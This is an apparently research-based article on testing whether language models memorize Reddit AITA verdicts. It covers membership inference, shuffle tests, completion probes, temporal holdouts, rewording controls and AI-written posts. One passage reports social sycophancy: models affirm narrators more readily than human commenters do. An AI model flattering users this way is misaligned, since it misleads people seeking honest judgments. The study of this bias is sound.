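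Duan and colleagues tested Min-K% and four other methods on Pythia models, using texts from the Pile and comparable texts that its builders had held back. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random training text higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the five methods scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on the Pile as a whole. On Hacker News, a discussion forum and the source in the test most like AITA, the best score was 0.565. Only computer code gave much better results, up to 0.69 for this model.

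Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, usually in about one pass, so a single document has little effect on the model. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones. The researchers also changed a small fraction of the words in training texts, and the detection methods often classified the altered texts as unseen more confidently than texts that really were unseen. The methods would probably also classify a lightly edited repost of an AITA story in the training data as unseen.

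Newer methods have improved on these results, but not by enough. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by both the simple zlib method and a method that needs labelled examples of seen and unseen text. Min-K%++, a later version of Min-K% that normalizes the probabilities before averaging them (*Gap-K%*, 2026), scored 0.56, against 0.66 for the original. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Mathematics problems from midtraining, which were unusually easy to detect, raised the averages. On pretraining text, where most AITA threads would be, the zlib method scored only 0.59.

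An AUC of 0.59 is too low for sorting AITA posts into seen and unseen. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold sorts about 56% of posts correctly when half of them are seen. In the earlier example, agreement was 80% on seen posts and 72% on unseen ones. If the sorting errors are unrelated to the model's verdicts, the posts labelled "seen" would show only about one point more agreement than those labelled "unseen", instead of eight, and a researcher could easily conclude that recall had no effect.

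### Old posts look old

Many early tests of membership inference gave much better results because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods. WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia material from before 2017 with material from after 2023. Duan and colleagues suggest that the methods were detecting this difference in age.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested the problem with classifiers that used only the texts, not the model. On eight evaluation datasets, these classifiers separated seen from unseen examples better than the published attacks did. Where a dataset splits seen and unseen texts by age, the dates they mention can be enough to tell them apart. An AITA post about a wedding cancelled in the first lockdown is clearly from around 2020, and one about a partner who asks ChatGPT for advice is from late 2022 or after. A program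 could sort such posts by age without any evidence that a particular model had trained on them.

*FiMMIA* (2025) ran similar checks on recent text and image benchmarks and still found severe differences in most of them. Shi and colleagues therefore matched their seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words then scored 0.50, which is chance. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the scores of some methods changed by as much as 0.42, so a poor comparison can easily produce a false finding of contamination or hide a real one.

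### More computing power, or more posts

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tests whether the methods fail because they are too weak. It uses LiRA, which trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This is close to the comparison behind counterfactual memorization. The paper applies LiRA to models with up to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

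Testing many texts together is more promising. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference can work if it combines weak evidence from many documents. Under the bell-curve assumption, even an AUC of 0.59 would put the average score of 500 seen posts about five standard errors above the average for 500 comparable unseen posts. Comparable posts are hard to find, since any difference in age or style also adds up over 500 posts. A positive result would show that the model had trained on posts from the collection, but not which ones or whether it had learned their verdicts.

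Most of these methods also need the probability of each token in the test text, which commercial services often don't provide. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) avoids this requirement with an audit that sends the model part of a document and examines what it generates. The audit tests whole collections, and the auditor must already have the documents, which is no obstacle with AITA. Its results would still be statistical, and *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (2026), which presents another recent method, warns against treating such results as definitive proof that a model trained on a particular text.

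### The order of a published file

A research dataset leaves a more distinctive clue than a single post, because its rows come in a particular order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses this to detect contamination without access to the training data. A tester measures the probability the model assigns to the dataset in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles of the rows. If the order of the rows has no meaning and the model never saw the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other to score highest. It would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating 999 random shuffles.

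The test could detect contamination in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, even when the dataset had only 1,000 examples and appeared only a few times in the training data. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, later used the test on small open models from Google, Meta and Mistral and found significant preferences for the published order of several multilingual test sets.

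This test suits research datasets such as O'Brien's file and Scruples. A positive result would be especially informative if the file lists each verdict beside its post, because the model would have trained on both together. But the test can't detect threads that a model trained on as separate web pages, because those pages have no fixed order.

If a file is in chronological order, with posts about Christmas quarrels followed by posts about New Year's parties, any good model may assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. The tester could shuffle posts only within the same week, or check that a model that predates the file's publication doesn't favor the published order. The tester would also have to divide the file into blocks, because a thousand average posts contain about 381,000 words, more than many models can process at once.

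### Asking the model to finish the story

Completion probes work on commercial models because they need only the model's text output. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text, asks for the exact continuation and compares it with the original. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models this way, giving them the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles. Six reproduced one riddle about a map almost word for word. Models that completed more riddles also solved more of them (a correlation of 0.88), which the paper presents as a sign of retrieval. But more capable models may be better at both recall and reasoning, and nine models are too few to rule that out.

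For an average AITA post, the model would receive about 150 words and have to supply the other 230. Not every match would count as recall, because anyone who knows the forum could guess that a post ends with "So, AITA?". In its strictest analysis, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, leaves out code and standard text, and ignores passages whose opening appears ten or more times in the training data. The last rule requires an open training corpus. It would also remove the most famous AITA threads, so a study of verdict recall should report those separately.

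A long, exact continuation of a post is strong evidence that the model trained on it. Failure to produce one is weak evidence that it didn't, because a model may have learned how a dispute ended without memorizing the wording, and developers often train chat models not to reproduce long texts. Even an exact continuation doesn't show that the model learned the verdict, since it could reproduce a post from Dolma perfectly without having connected it to any of the comments.

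A verdict probe would test recall of the outcome itself by giving the model only a thread's title and asking which verdict the forum reached. The title gives the model little to reason from, but it supplies the opening words, which Xu and colleagues found to be the strongest cue for recall. Guessing NTA would be right most of the time, so the probe should use equal numbers of NTA and YTA threads. Some titles also give the answer away. The tester could measure this by giving the same titles to people who don't know the threads, or to a model that finished training before they appeared. Accuracy well above both baselines would be evidence of recall, especially on threads with misleading titles.

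Even then, the model might not use the memory in an ordinary evaluation. A model that can recall the forum's YTA verdict might still answer NTA when a user asks for its opinion, or it might answer YTA without relying on the memory. The final comparison therefore has to use the same prompt as the original evaluation.

### A test that open models would allow

The first OLMo models make such a comparison possible, because researchers can search everything they trained on. They could proceed as follows:

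1. Choose a few thousand AITA posts from before April 2023, when Dolma's Reddit data end, and search the whole corpus for distinctive passages from each.
2. Read the matching documents and sort the posts into those with no match, those that appear without a verdict, and those that appear in the same document as their verdict. Search separately for retellings.
3. Ask the model to judge every post with the usual evaluation prompt.
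4. Compare agreement between groups after matching posts on verdict, length, date and how divided the commenters were.

The most useful comparison is between posts that appear in the training data with their verdicts and posts that appear without them. The model has trained on both, so familiarity with the stories should explain less of the difference. A thread's popularity could still distort the result, because threads that people copy in full may be easier to judge than threads nobody reposts. Researchers could check this with a model trained on neither group, as in the difference-in-differences estimate.

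Dolma's length limit also creates a natural experiment. The corpus can include a winning comment of 510 characters but not one of 490, while the post may be included either way. Threads just above and just below the limit should otherwise be similar, so higher agreement just above it would suggest that the model had linked the comment to the post, even though they were separate documents. The effect might be small, because other long comments with the same label would often remain.

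The clearest test would be to add threads to the training data deliberately, as Wei and colleagues did with exam questions. Researchers could continue training an open model on a random selection of new AITA threads, with the verdict reversed in half of them. They would then have the model judge the posts and compare its answers with those of a copy trained on the same stories without verdicts. If the first model gave the reversed verdicts more often, it would be recalling them, since neither the forum's norms nor the facts of the case would lead it to those verdicts. By varying the number of copies of each thread, the researchers could also estimate how many times a verdict must appear in training before a model repeats it. The result would probably overstate recall in ordinary models, because models best recall text from near the end of training.

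## Tests on posts written after training ended

Recall can't help a model with posts published after its training cut-off, so researchers can rule out most of it by testing the model only on such posts, without searching any training data. Such a test set is called a temporal holdout. The two main studies that compare models with the AITA crowd in this way use posts from 2022–23 and from 2024.

### Seven models on posts from 2022 and 2023

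Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected AITA posts from 1 October 2022 to 26 March 2023. As far as they knew, these were the most recent posts that none of their models had trained on. From an initial 13,205 posts, they excluded deleted posts, very short posts and posts with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 25, which left 10,826. They used the label in the top comment as the crowd verdict.

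Each model received the full post and instructions that named the forum and defined its five labels. The model had to return one label and a paragraph of reasons. The researchers ran every model three times on every post, except GPT-4, which they ran twice to save money.

| | Share of NTA | Share of YTA | Alpha with the crowd | Alpha with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 76.4% | 17.0% | | |
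| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | 79.3% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 came closest to the crowd, but it agreed with itself across runs far more often than it agreed with the crowd, so random variation explains little of their disagreement. Llama 2 blamed the poster alone in four posts out of five. Mistral mostly answered NAH or ESH. Its explanations focused on whether anyone deserved to be called an "asshole", whereas the forum uses the word only to assign fault. Llama 2 and Mistral gave so few NTA answers that neither could have matched the crowd on more than about 22% of posts, however well it understood them.

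Mistral's alpha of −0.52 is too low for a version of alpha that treats the labels as unordered categories, since with these label frequencies two judges who disagreed on every post would score about −0.38. The researchers probably used a version that places the labels on a scale and counts some disagreements as larger than others. AITA's labels have no natural order, and a different order would have given different scores. GPT-4's 0.34 is therefore hard to compare with alphas from other studies or to convert into a share of matching verdicts.

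Sachdeva and van Nuenen also report a result that doesn't depend on alpha. They extracted the labels from 476,183 comments on these posts and found that when more of the seven models answered NTA on a post, a larger share of commenters had done the same, on average. The same was true of YTA. Repeated runs of each of the four commercial models showed a similar relationship. The models' answers thus tracked how divided the crowd was, as well as which side won.

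Models could still miss what the crowd cared about. In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy the morning-after pill for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety and would have had to ask an employee to unlock it. The poster thought her sister should learn to do it herself. The top comment said YTA, because a lesson in confidence wasn't worth the risk of an unwanted pregnancy. GPT-4 answered NAH, and Claude and PaLM answered NTA. Most of the models weighed support against independence as if the errand were ordinary. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 matched the crowd, but Llama 2's match means little because it answered YTA to almost everything. The researchers chose this post partly because it drew so many different verdicts, so it isn't typical.

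### Whether the posts were new to every model

Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose model versions whose training data did not overlap with the posts, but they add that not all developers provided this information. The posts may therefore not have been new to several of the seven models.

According to OpenAI's technical report, most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, a year before the first post, but a small amount is later. GPT-4 Turbo has a later cut-off. Meta's documentation gives a cut-off of September 2022 for Llama 2's pretraining data, just before the first post, but July 2023 for some of its post-training data. Claude 3 Haiku has a cut-off of August 2023, according to *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, so its training data could include the whole collection. PaLM 2 came out in May 2023, Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Gemma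 7B in February 2024, so all three could have trained on at least some of the posts.

Claude 3 Haiku's alpha was half that of GPT-4, although Haiku should have had the advantage if agreement came mainly from recall. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but GPT-4 had the best score and had probably trained on few or none of the posts.

The study estimates agreement without recall, at least for GPT-4. It can't show how much higher agreement would be on posts from the training data, because it didn't test the models on older posts under the same conditions.

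A holdout also stops working once newer models are trained on it. The Reddit data in the Dolma corpus run to March 2023, so the first OLMo models may have been trained on these same posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen left out newer models because they thought the posts were probably in those models' training data, and their 2026 study of reworded posts had to deal with recall another way.

### Rewritten posts from 2024

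*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used later posts and tried to disguise them. The researchers collected 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept the replies labelled NTA or YTA, which were 98.6% of the total, and recoded them as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They kept the full split of verdicts in each thread, not just the winning verdict.

GPT-4o mini then rewrote each post as a plain account of the conflict, without the forum's phrases and framing. The researchers asked it three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from AITA, and discarded any post that got even one yes. Only 7.2% passed, leaving 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

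To check that the rewriting kept the facts, they showed 100 people five dilemmas each, either all original or all rewritten. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about who was telling the story, what the dispute was about, how many parties it involved and which action was at issue. Depending on the question, 86% to 92% of the answers about rewritten posts matched the most common answer about the originals.

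Some rewritten stories leave it unclear whose behavior the model should judge. In one published example, a 16-year-old cashier unknowingly breaks a store rule, and her older sister, who is her supervisor, files a disciplinary report. The model must say whether the "main actor" behaved acceptably, but either sister could be the main actor. A model that judged the wrong one would appear to disagree with the crowd's values.

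### Recognizing the genre

The filter was meant to remove posts that a model might remember, but it was detecting a type of story, usually a quarrel at home or at work in which someone's conduct is in doubt. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* gives GPT-4o mini's cut-off as October 2023, nine months before the earliest of these posts. Unless its training data was added to later, the model can't have remembered any of them, yet it flagged 92.8%. A model can recognize this type of story without remembering the post or its verdict.

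Conversely, a model might have learned about a famous case and its verdict from a newspaper without connecting the story with Reddit. The filter would keep that case, even though the model's knowledge of the verdict could inflate agreement.

The dates of these posts already protect against recall, so the filter adds little protection. It may still be useful because a model that recognizes a story as an AITA post may imitate the forum's regulars instead of giving the judgment it would give a user who asked for advice. However, the filter keeps only the 7% of stories that least resemble AITA, and results on those may not hold for the other 93%.

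The posts' dates don't rule out memorization equally well for every model. The 2025 preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes the posts as later than the "GPT cut-off", but the study also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose cut-off is July 2024, the first month of the collection.

### Agreement by level of consensus

The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it, with the randomness of its output turned up so that its answers could vary. They then compared the two splits:

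$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}}(1) - P_i^{\text{LLM}}(1)\right|$$

Here $P_i(1)$ is the share of "acceptable" judgments about the conduct in dilemma $i$. If that share is 90% for commenters and 70% for a model, the distance is 0.20, and a lower distance is better.

The average distance from the commenters was 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models, 0.29 to 0.33 for the three Claude models, and 0.31 to 0.34 for the other four. A "council" that drew its answers from all the models had the lowest average, 0.22. Distance depended heavily on how much the commenters agreed. It was smallest where at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, where only 50% to 60% took the majority side, it rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council.

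The overall averages are less impressive than they look. The dataset has nearly the same number of dilemmas (323 or 324) in each of five bands of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so a program that tossed a coin would also average about 0.25. It would do very well on the most divided dilemmas (about 0.05) and very badly on the clearest (0.45). A program that always gave the majority's answer would average 0.25 too, but it would score 0.45 on the most divided dilemmas and 0.05 on the clearest.

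Only the breakdown by consensus distinguishes these two programs, and the real models resemble the second. The OpenAI models have an average distance of 0.25, and a distance of 0.34 in the most divided band. If the distance falls evenly from one band to the next, it is about 0.16 in the band with the clearest consensus. These models therefore seem to agree with a large majority most of the time, though less reliably than a program that had access to the verdicts.

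A model that had memorized every official verdict would also behave much like the second program, so the pattern across the bands isn't evidence against recall. The evidence comes from the posts' dates, because a model that could only recall verdicts would have none to recall for a post written after its training ended. It would do no better on clear cases than its guessing habits allowed.

One such habit is to approve of the narrator, which would agree with the crowd on the many threads where most commenters also approve. The researchers checked for this with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. On the original posts, the divergence between models and commenters was 0.12 where more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but above 0.35 where more than 90% condemned the narrator. On the rewritten posts, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.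 A habit of approving can't explain the result on the rewritten posts, because the models matched the crowd's condemnations almost as well as its approvals.

The researchers attribute the lopsided result on the original posts to social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users and their conduct more than other people would. A model could also produce this result because it often saw "NTA" after posts in this style during training. The rewriting removed the narrator's appeal for a verdict and the forum's style, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

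None of this is evidence against norm learning. A model that has absorbed the forum's standards from thousands of threads should do best on clear cases, because the standards all support the same verdict. A model that uses case reasoning should also do best on them. If a man takes his roommate's rent money and spends it on a holiday, the model can condemn him because AITA always condemns such people or because he stole the money, and a single verdict doesn't show which.

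The models differed from the commenters more in their reasons than in their verdicts. The researchers sorted the values mentioned on each side into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. The researchers then gave the models profiles of the values that commenters tend to mention on the same topic, which reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.08. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05, but flipping a coin would also give 0.05 there, so part of the improvement may come from more varied answers. On another 300 AITA dilemmas, the profiles reduced the distance from 0.24 to 0.11.

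### Unpublished experiments as a parallel

Social scientists have used the same logic to test whether models can predict the results of experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.85. For studies still unpublished at GPT-4's training cut-off, the correlation was 0.90.

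If GPT-4 had relied mainly on stored results, the correlation should have dropped sharply for the unpublished studies. It was higher, but that doesn't mean exposure made predictions worse, because the unpublished studies are a different set and correlations tend to be higher in sets where the true effects vary more. The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and again reports high correlations for studies that were not public at the cut-off.

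In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Recalled results would have been the right size. The error suggests that the model had a general sense of what changes American opinion, which is close to what learning norms would mean on AITA.

The parallel between survey experiments and AITA threads is limited, because a model could easily rely on recall for the threads and not for the experiments. A popular thread has many copies and a one-word outcome, while the results of an obscure experiment may exist in one table of one PDF.

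### What can spoil a holdout

Some problems inflate a model's performance on supposedly new posts, which hides recall. Others lower it artificially, which can create the appearance of recall where there is none.

The most basic problem is a wrong cut-off date. In the earlier example, a model agrees with the crowd on 80% of seen posts and 72% of unseen ones, which implies that it recalled the verdict on 29% of the seen posts. If the tester has the date wrong and a quarter of the "unseen" posts were in the training data, agreement on that group rises to 74% and the estimate of recall falls to 23% (0.06 / 0.26). To guard against this, the tester can leave a gap of several months between the stated cut-off and the first post, or check whether the model knows about events from the period. But a model may know little about the last months before its cut-off, because people keep writing about events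 for years afterwards, so ignorance of the news doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen a particular post.

Post-training can add material from after the pretraining cut-off. For Llama 2, the whole 2022–23 collection falls between the end of the pretraining data and the end of the post-training data. Post-training datasets are much smaller, but training examples that pair AITA posts with verdicts would teach recall more directly than a web page does. Developers also replace commercial models under the same name, and the new version may have a later cut-off.

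Web search removes the protection of the cut-off. A model with a search tool can look up a distinctive sentence from the post and read the thread's verdict. Blocking Reddit isn't enough, because *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* describes dozens of podcasts, blogs and video channels that retell posts from the site. The tester has to turn off every tool that reaches the internet, which is easier through an API than in a consumer app.

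Posts written after training ended can also repeat old disputes. Many AITA disputes recur with small changes, such as a wedding without children or a relative who wants a loan, and some posters copy older threads. If a new post closely matches a famous one, the model may repeat the famous post's verdict. Spiesberger and colleagues found a related effect, in which training on half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half. The tester can search older threads for close matches and report agreement on those posts separately. However, the line between recalling a similar case and having learned a norm from it is blurry, and selecting posts by date doesn't make it clearer.

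Changes in the forum have the opposite effect and can inflate the estimate of recall. Suppose AITA becomes harsher on people who cut off their parents. A model that learned the older standard will match fewer of the new verdicts, and the tester may mistake this drop in agreement for a loss of recall. If such changes account for three of the eight points between 80% and 72%, the estimate of recall falls from 29% to 20%.

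Researchers could measure this drift by training a small classifier on old threads, as Alhassan and colleagues did, and testing it on both new threads and old ones held back from training. Lower accuracy on the new threads than on the old ones must come from changes in the forum, the topics or the way people write.

### Posts and comments written by AI

AI-written text is a growing problem for holdouts, because the newest posts are the most likely to contain it. Estimates vary widely:

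- *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that machine-written text was marginal on Reddit as a whole but reached up to 9% in some communities in some months. It calls its own estimate very conservative. Communities for social support had more than most.
- *r/ADHD* (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 100 posts a year from a forum about attention deficit disorder. The detector flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. With so few posts, the true share for 2025 could be anywhere from 14% to 30%.
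- Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that 23% of AITA posts were potentially written by AI.
- ReddVisible's *AI is Burning Mods Out*, a newsletter, passes on one moderator's estimate that up to half of submissions involve AI in some form, including posts that people wrote themselves and polished with ChatGPT. AITA bans AI content.

The last two sources are weak, and the moderator's figure covers a much wider range of uses. But the blog's 23% is close to the 21% from the ADHD forum in the same year. AITA posts are also long, and 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that in Pangram's data on what its users read, longer posts were more likely to be AI-generated on every platform studied.

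The 2022–23 collection should contain almost no AI-written posts, since it begins two months before ChatGPT's release. The 2024 collection probably contains some. A holdout for a model released in 2026 may need posts from 2025 or 2026, when a fifth or more could be AI-written.

An AI-written post from after training ended is still new to the model, so the model can't recall the crowd's verdict on it. But a chatbot that invents a family quarrel will probably use a familiar plot and make the narrator clearly right or clearly wrong. Such posts are easier to judge, so they raise the model's agreement with the crowd on the newest posts and hide the effect of recall on the old ones.

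AI-written comments are a bigger problem because they change the crowd verdict that models are compared against. Suppose 55% of the people who comment on a thread say YTA, but AI programs write a fifth of the labelled comments and always say NTA. NTA then leads by 56% to 44%. A tested model that answers NTA will appear to agree with the crowd, although most of the people said YTA.

The available evidence suggests that AI-written text affects comments less than posts. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, applied AI-text detectors to 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 26 informational and 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-written posts rose two to three percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities. The share of AI-written comments did not rise more in the informational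 communities, but it could have risen equally in both. Detectors also do worse on short texts, and many AITA comments are a line or two long.

### Comparing models trained before and after a window

A tester can deal with several of these problems at once by comparing two models on two groups of posts. The older model's cut-off falls before a certain window of time, and the newer model's falls after it. Both models may have trained on posts from before the window, but only the newer one can have trained on posts from inside it. The following percentages of agreement with the crowd are invented:

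| | Posts from before the window | Posts from inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 78% | 70% |
| Newer model | 82% | 80% |
| Improvement | 4 points | 10 points |

The older model may do worse on the window posts for reasons other than recall, and the newer model's better scores on both groups could be general progress. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one improvement from the other:

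$$(80 - 70) - (82 - 78) = 6 \text{ points}$$

If the newer model had improved by only 4 points on the window posts, it would have reached 74%. The recall formula then gives 0.06 / 0.26, so the newer model recalled the verdicts on about 23% of the window posts.

This again assumes equal general progress on both groups, but the older model was wrong on only 22% of the earlier posts, which left less room for improvement there. The newer model corrected about a fifth of those errors. If it had corrected the same proportion of errors on the window posts without recall, it would have reached 75.5%. The effect then shrinks to 4.5 points, and the recalled share to about 19%.

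The newer model may also recall more of the earlier posts than the older one, because it is larger or was trained on more copies of them. In that case, some of the 4 points also come from recall, and the estimate is too low. A third group of posts, written after both cut-offs, provides a check. Neither model can recall those verdicts, so any improvement on them comes from general progress. Norms can still confound the comparison, because the newer model has also trained on more recent threads and may reflect the forum's current standards better.

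The test needs a lot of posts. Suppose only one of the two models matches the crowd on about 20% of posts. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point effect would then run from about 0.5 to 11.5 points with 500 posts in each group, and from about 3 to 9 points with 2,000.

Suitable pairs of models exist. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* used several to check whether models had memorized a published survey. It compared Claude 3 Haiku (training cut-off August 2023) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (July 2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku (July 2024), and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2023) with Llama 4 Maverick (August 2024). It also checked whether models with later cut-offs made smaller errors, but that trend is hard to interpret because later models tend to be better anyway.

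For AITA, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 would work with the 2024 collection, which falls between their cut-offs. The Llama pair would need posts from January to July 2024. Open models are safer because, as Bickley notes, companies can change or retire commercial ones without notice, and the older model must stay available for this design. The tester should also use equal numbers of NTA and YTA threads in each group. Otherwise, a newer model could improve more on the group with more NTA verdicts just by answering NTA more often, and the difference would look like recall.

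## Tests that reword the same case

Posting dates rule out recall only for new posts, but a researcher can test old posts by rewording them. In a paraphrase control, the researcher rewrites each post without changing its morally relevant facts and has the model judge both versions. If the model was recalling verdicts from the original wording, some of its verdicts should change on the reworded posts.

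A model's verdict can change for reasons other than failed recall. Models often answer differently when they get the same prompt again, they react to tone, and rewriting can accidentally alter a fact. Researchers therefore need to compare the flip rate (the share of verdicts that change) on old posts with the rate on posts that the model can't have memorized. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the best baseline so far.

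### Eleven edits to posts from early 2025

They collected 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven edited versions of each:

- Three surface edits removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence.
- Two viewpoint edits retold the post as a first-person or third-person dilemma and removed all forum language.
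- Six persuasion edits added a line meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Four models judged every version. Each model also judged the original three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. Any change to a different one of the five labels counted as a flip, even a change from NTA to NAH, although both labels clear the poster.

| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint edits | Persuasion edits | Repetition |
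|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

These flips show that the models are sensitive to the form of a post. The models had no memorized verdicts on these posts to lose, because Qwen2.5 and the original DeepSeek V3 came out in 2024 and the stated training cut-offs of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in the same year. So if a quarter of the verdicts change when old posts are reworded, that isn't evidence of recall, since models with no memory of the threads change their verdicts about as often.

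Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts. Both thought the core conflict had survived in every one, and both gave 94 an overall pass. They agreed much less about unintended changes. One found them in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their agreement rate of 75% implies that they flagged only one post in common. The audit is good evidence that the edits preserved the basic dispute, but it can't rule out subtle shifts in how responsible someone seems. The researchers acknowledge that even a careful change of viewpoint can cause such shifts.

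The study also measured only whether a model's verdicts stayed the same, not whether they agreed with the crowd's. A model that always answers NTA would have a flip rate of zero, and a model that flips often might be moving towards or away from the crowd's verdicts.

### How much of a flip rate is noise

The repetition column is meant as a noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is run again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits, at 7.5%, mostly stay within this floor of 8.3%. However, the two percentages count different things. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which a model's three runs were not unanimous. On nearly all of those posts, only one run differed, so about 2.8% of individual verdicts departed from the majority. A fourth run would depart from it perhaps 3% to 6% of the time, so surface edits probably do change a few verdicts. For GPT-4.1,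 the rate for surface edits exceeds even the published noise floor.

Noise is also concentrated in certain posts. The researchers ran 200 posts fifteen times and measured how widely each model's answers spread:

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave label $k$. This normalized entropy is 0 if every run gives the same label and 1 if the five labels are equally common. Twelve NTA answers and three NAH answers give an entropy of 0.31. Posts with an entropy of 0.4 were about twice as likely to flip after an edit as posts with an entropy of 0.05.

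NTA verdicts flipped least often, and ESH and NAH verdicts flipped most often. The published flip rates for individual verdicts, from 8.9% for NTA to 54.0% for NAH, are too high to fit the overall rate of 12.4%, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Given that ranking, a set of old posts with many clear NTA cases would look more stable than a set of new posts that divided the crowd, even if the model had memorized none of them.

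A flip rate no higher than noise can also contain a real effect. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to change only the gendered words in 11,270 AITA posts, an edit on the border between rewording a case and changing its facts. GPT-5 mini's verdict changed in 10.7% of comparisons between versions. But when it judged the same text five times, 7% to 10% of its verdicts differed from the majority, and two single runs would disagree at least that often. Noise could therefore account for the whole flip rate, but it would have split the flips about evenly between men and women, and 73% of them favored women.

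Checking which way verdicts move would help distinguish lost recall from noise. If a researcher runs each version of a case once, noise should move the model's verdicts towards the crowd's as often as away from them. If rewording stops the model from recalling the crowd's verdicts, its own should mainly move away from them.

### What the viewpoint edits changed

"Viewpoint" is a misleading name for the edits that caused the most flips, because AITA posts are already in the first person and the first-person edit still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. In one published example, it changed "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The third-person edit, which called the poster "the main person", flipped 27.3%, only six points more.

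The instructions changed along with the story. For an original post, the prompt named the forum and defined labels such as YTA and NTA. For the retold versions, it called the text an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault". The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of the rewriting, the removal of the forum's name and the new labels, and the study can't separate them. A model may imitate the forum only when the prompt names AITA. To do that, it would need to have learned the forum's norms, but not to have memorized the post.

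About 55% of these flips, or roughly 13% of all verdicts on the retold versions, changed whether the model blamed the poster. Of those flips, 1,852 moved towards blame and 1,254 away from it, so models became somewhat harsher without the forum's language. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also removed that language from its posts.

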